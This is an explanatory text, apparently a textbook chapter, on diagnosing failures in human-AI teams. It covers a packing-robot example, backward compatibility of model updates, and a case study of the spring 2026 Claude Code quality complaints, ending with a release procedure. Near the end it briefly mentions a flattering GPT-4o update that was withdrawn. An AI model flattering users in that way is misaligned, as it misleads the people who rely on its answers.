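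Changing a parameter can hide a fault that lies elsewhere. Raising the robot's minimum distance reduces collisions with a packer whose movements it predicts badly, but doesn't improve the predictions. The robot's behaviour changes with the parameter, as the table describes, even though the cause of the bad predictions is in the training data.

Testing with simulated users instead of people can also distort the diagnosis. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people. With people, the cause was more often on the user's side, such as an ambiguous request or a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might spend months improving the agent's accuracy when it first needs to handle unclear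 requests better.

### A diagnosis from complaint to cause

Suppose a packing robot works well at one depot and badly at another. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each complete order, and practised with a model of human behaviour based on recordings from the first depot. At the second depot, packers complain that it "keeps grabbing my things".

The developer counts a clash whenever the robot and the packer reach for the same item. The team has 6 clashes an hour at the first depot and 24 at the second, where it completes 21 orders an hour instead of 28. Completing fewer orders also lowers the reward, so clashing does not earn the robot points. Five robots trained from the original design, each from a different random starting point, have between 21 and 26 clashes an hour at the second depot.

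Next the developer checks what the packers believe. They predict the robot's next item correctly in 40 of 100 pauses, and in 75 of 100 after a short explanation of how the robot chooses items. Clashes fall only to 20, so mistaken beliefs are a small part of the problem.

The robot fails only with unfamiliar people, which suggests that the training data is the cause. The developer still tests all four choices, starting from the original design each time and leaving out the explanation. None of the packers in these tests appears in the recordings.

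| Change | Clashes per hour | Complete orders per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 21 |
| Parameter: minimum distance raised from 0.5 to 0.8 metres | 17 | 17 |
| Objective: penalty for each clash | 22 | 21 |
| Method: planning with predictions of the partner's moves | 23 | 21 |
| Data: human model based on the second depot's packers | 9 | 26 |
| New human model and penalty together | 3 | 28 |

The greater distance reduces clashes, but the robot stops so often that the team completes fewer orders. The results for the penalty and the new method could be due to chance. Only the new human model clearly improves both measures. When the developer reinstalls the old robot for a day, clashes return to 23 an hour.

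The recordings show why. Packers at the first depot start with the heaviest item, so the robot learned to start with the lightest. Packers at the second depot take whatever is closest, which is often the item the robot has chosen.

The penalty seemed useless alone because the old human model hardly ever clashed with the robot, so training rarely applied it. The new model clashes often enough for the robot to learn from the penalty. Alone, the penalty cut clashes by 2 an hour and the new model cut them by 15. Adding those effects would leave 7 clashes an hour, but using both changes leaves only 3.

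The developer then takes the retrained robot back to the first depot. Clashes there have risen from 6 an hour to 14, because the robot's training no longer includes people who start with the heaviest item. Training with both human models and the penalty reduces clashes to 4 an hour at each depot.

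## Changing a machine that people already work with

Once a developer has found the cause of a mismatch, fixing it means changing a machine that people already work with. This can harm the team even if the new version is better. Over months of use, people learn where they can trust a machine and stop checking its work there. If an update moves some of the machine's errors into those cases, what people learned is no longer true.

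A year before their work on training for the team's payoff, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make the wrong decision for some of them.

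### Counting the answers an update loses

Bansal and colleagues measure this effect with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 90 right, but the new one fails on 6 of the 80 that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
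|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 74/80, or 92.5%. Suppose also that the user knows which 80 cases the old version gets right. She accepts its answers to those without checking, and solves the other 20 herself without mistakes. With the old version, the team makes no errors. After the update, she still accepts the machine's answers to the same 80 cases, but 6 of them are now wrong, so the team makes 6 errors even though the machine's own errors have halved from 20 to 10. The 16 cases that the new version has learned to solve don't help yet, because she still does them herself.

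The score treats all cases alike, although an error on a case the old version got right does harm only if someone relied on the machine there. If the user had trusted the old version on only 50 of its 80 correct cases, and all 6 new errors fell among the other 30, the update would not hurt her. Bansal and colleagues call such an update *locally compatible* with that user. A developer with thousands of users can seldom find out when each one trusts the machine, so the overall score is a cautious substitute, and an update that scores 100% is safe for all of them.

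### An experiment with a changing partner

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the object checked, which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing.

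Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. People could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could become good at the task itself.

Each game had 150 objects. After the 75th, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group got a compatible update. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. A participant who kept checking every blue square lost nothing, and one who noticed that Marvin was now right about the large ones could earn more. This update improved the team's results. In another group, the update made Marvin fail on some objects that it used to get right. These participants did worse than people who had no update, even though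 their Marvin was more accurate.

The game had a simple pattern of errors and gave feedback after every object, so people at work would probably take longer to relearn. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which people who got little feedback fell back on rules of thumb and so relied on the machine too much in some cases and too little in others. On the other hand, one wrong answer in the game cancelled four right ones, so an incompatible update would do less damage where mistakes matter less.

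### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the old version. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance, for errors on cases that the old version got right:

new loss = log-loss + λ × (log-loss if the old version was right, otherwise 0)

The weight λ determines how much compatibility counts. With λ = 1, a case that the old version got right counts twice, and every other case counts once.

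They first measured how compatible updates are without the penalty. For each of three prediction tasks, they trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results of 500 runs. The ranking score in the table is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher probability than a random negative one.

| Task | Model | Ranking score, old | Ranking score, new | Compatibility |
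|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Linear | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Small network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Linear | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit risk | Small network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Linear | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Small network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

Every new version ranked cases better than the old one, but each got at least 24% of the old version's correct cases wrong. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so this share may be smaller in practice.

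When the researchers added the penalty to the linear models and raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance. Raising λ further made the new version perform noticeably worse. They also tried penalising departures from the old version's probabilities. This worked less well because the new version copied the old one's badly calibrated confidence and, in one variant, its mistakes.

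These models were small, and the penalty may do less in large networks, where weighting some errors more heavily had little lasting effect. Fitting the penalty to individual users can help some more than others. In one test in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), the best personalised version improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 60.5% for one group of users and 3.9% for another. Some other ways of personalising made the trade-off worse.

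Updated large language models also get some questions wrong that their previous versions answered correctly. Researchers call each such error a *negative flip*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of open models. In one, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new model named the howler monkey. The old model's low confidence in an answer did not fully explain which answers flipped, and no single signal predicted the flips in every update.

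A developer can also keep both versions and choose between their answers case by case, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes. With perfect choices, the two versions in the example would together get 96 of the 100 cases right. But the system would have to know which answer to use, and someone would have to pay to run both versions.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

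In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that the coding agent Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, whose learned weights stayed the same.

| Change | Aim | In effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high as the default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April | Parameter |
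| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning after an hour's break | A faster restart | 26 March to 10 April | Defect |
| A limit of 25 words between tool calls, and usually 100 in a final reply | Less wordy replies | 16 to 20 April | Parameter, in the form of an instruction |

The word limits count as parameters, although they were written as a line in the model's system prompt. Unlike the word limits, the repeated deletion was unintended. Engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after a break, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage allowances faster.

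Internal tests failed to prevent the problems, for a different reason in each case. Tests of reduced reasoning effort had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff and later called it the wrong one, so its mistake was misjudging what users wanted.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

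The word limits passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider range of tests. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the word limits in place. An average like this can hide a larger disruption. A net loss of 3 correct answers in 100 could mean that a model lost 3 and gained none, or that it lost 10 and gained 7. The second case would upset far more of what users had learned about the model.

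Because the changes affected different groups of users at different times, together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary grumbling. Judging by the dates, only the lower effort and the bug overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April.

### Why most people kept the default

Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in a dialog box inside the product. It later added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

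Some people probably never noticed the change. When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the new default on the forum Hacker News in April, one user replied that they had noticed it only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day of work. Others may have preferred faster replies or taken the default as expert advice. Users also notice a shorter wait at once but never see the better code that more effort would have produced. The number of people who keep a default is therefore weak evidence that it suits them.

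Cherny wrote that his team tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf, and that it would ideally have launched the model at medium effort. A developer can follow that principle by keeping current users' settings and applying the new default only to new users. Anthropic instead raised the default again, to extra high for Opus 4.7 and high for its other models. Anthropic's July 2026 guide, *Claude Code effort level and model selection*, still recommends starting from each model's default. It explains that effort also affects how many files the agent reads, how many tools it uses and how long it works before checking in with the user.

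### What users criticised

Much of the anger was about how Anthropic communicated. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and rationing it. The company replied that it never intentionally makes its models worse and that the problems had specific technical causes. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* called latency "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. The published facts can't establish the motive, because less reasoning saves both time and computing power.

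The developer Simon Willison noted that the complaints had a real basis, but stressed that the models were not to blame (Willison, 2026). The size of the decline is less clear. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), she found that the agent had gone from reading files before acting to editing first. Lower effort could have contributed if the setting already affected how many files the agent read. But Cherny, replying to one analysis of this kind, warned that stored transcripts no longer contained the model's reasoning, which could make it seem to reason less than it did. Nolan also cites the head of a security firm whose team measured a 47% fall in code quality. The 3% from Anthropic's test is far lower, but it covers only the word limits.

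Users of automated pipelines also worried that when quality drops, the damage may surface only several tasks later, whereas a programmer who watches the agent can correct it. According to InfoQ, one user also reported that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same build as the public, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. The company gave all subscribers a fresh usage allowance and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

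### A procedure for releasing a change

These measures, together with the research on compatibility, suggest five steps:

1. *Announce the change before it takes effect.* The notice should tell people what will change, when, whom it affects and how to adapt or opt out. Because people miss dialog boxes and pipelines can't read them, pipelines should be able to stay on a fixed version until someone chooses to move.
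2. *Run the old and new versions on the same cases.* These should include the cases that users rely on most, such as the kinds of answer they usually accept unedited. Count lost and gained answers separately. Replacing a single component calls for the same check, and *RAGFlip* (2026) does this query by query for the search component that supplies a language model with documents.
3. *Remove instructions one at a time to see what each does.* Then test suspicious ones together. Anthropic found that its word limits did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, and an instruction may look harmless until another is present.
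4. *Release gradually, one change at a time.* Start with a small share of users and compare them with the rest. The trial has to last long enough for unusual conditions to occur, such as a session that someone resumes after lunch.
5. *Keep a way back.* Store the old version with its settings and instructions, and decide in advance what result would bring it back.

Small declines in the success rate are hard to detect in the fourth step. If the rate falls from 90% to 87%, the developer needs about 1,800 tasks with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The developer usually needs fewer when both versions run on the same recorded cases, so the second step is worth doing thoroughly.

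Reverting an update works best early, before users adapt to the new version, because the return to the old version is another update. Suppose the user in the 100-case example now trusts the new version on the 90 cases it gets right. The old version gets only 74 of those right, so reverting has a compatibility of 82%, lower than the original update's 92.5%. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after three days, and Anthropic removed the word limits after four, but the lower effort setting lasted 34 days. Reverting also does not fix any faulty code that people accepted in the meantime.

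If something goes wrong, users need to know before the developer has a full explanation. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, recommends telling users that an investigation is under way even when nobody knows the cause. Anthropic's full account came about seven weeks after the first change. With an earlier notice, people would have known to check the agent's work more carefully while the faults were active.

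### When compatibility is worth the loss of accuracy

A developer may have to choose between a more accurate update and a more compatible one. Suppose that, instead of the version that gets 90 cases right, the developer could release one that gets 86 right, including all 80 that the old version got right. To compare them, the table shows the team's earnings per 100 cases at the payments used in the Marvin game, assuming the user can eventually learn exactly where each version fails.

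| Version | With the user's old habits | After she has adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 80 right | 320 cents | – |
| New, 90 right with 6 lost | 200 cents | 360 cents |
| New, 86 right with none lost | 320 cents | 344 cents |

If she needs 100 cases to adapt, the more accurate version is 120 cents behind by the time she has done so. It then gains 16 cents per 100 cases, so it takes another 750 cases to catch up. For a team that handles 200 cases a month, that is more than four months, including the time she needs to adapt. The team therefore does better with the compatible versions if the developer releases a similar update every three months, but with the more accurate one if there is only one update a year. If the penalty were 4 cents instead of 16, catching up would take only 300 cases after she has adapted.

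Compatibility matters little where someone checks every answer or where most users are new. Showing well-calibrated confidence can also reduce the need for it, because people can then accept answers above a chosen confidence level instead of relying on their memory of when the machine is wrong. However, Bansal and colleagues caution that many models' confidence is badly calibrated. Developers could also explain the new error pattern to users, but updates may be too frequent to retrain users each time, and the changes may be too scattered to summarise.

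Some faults need fixing at once, even if the new behaviour surprises people. If the packing robot can strike someone, the developer should stop or correct it immediately and warn the packers that it will move differently. If a change only makes packing faster, the developer can wait, try the new version at one bench and let the packers there report what surprised them.
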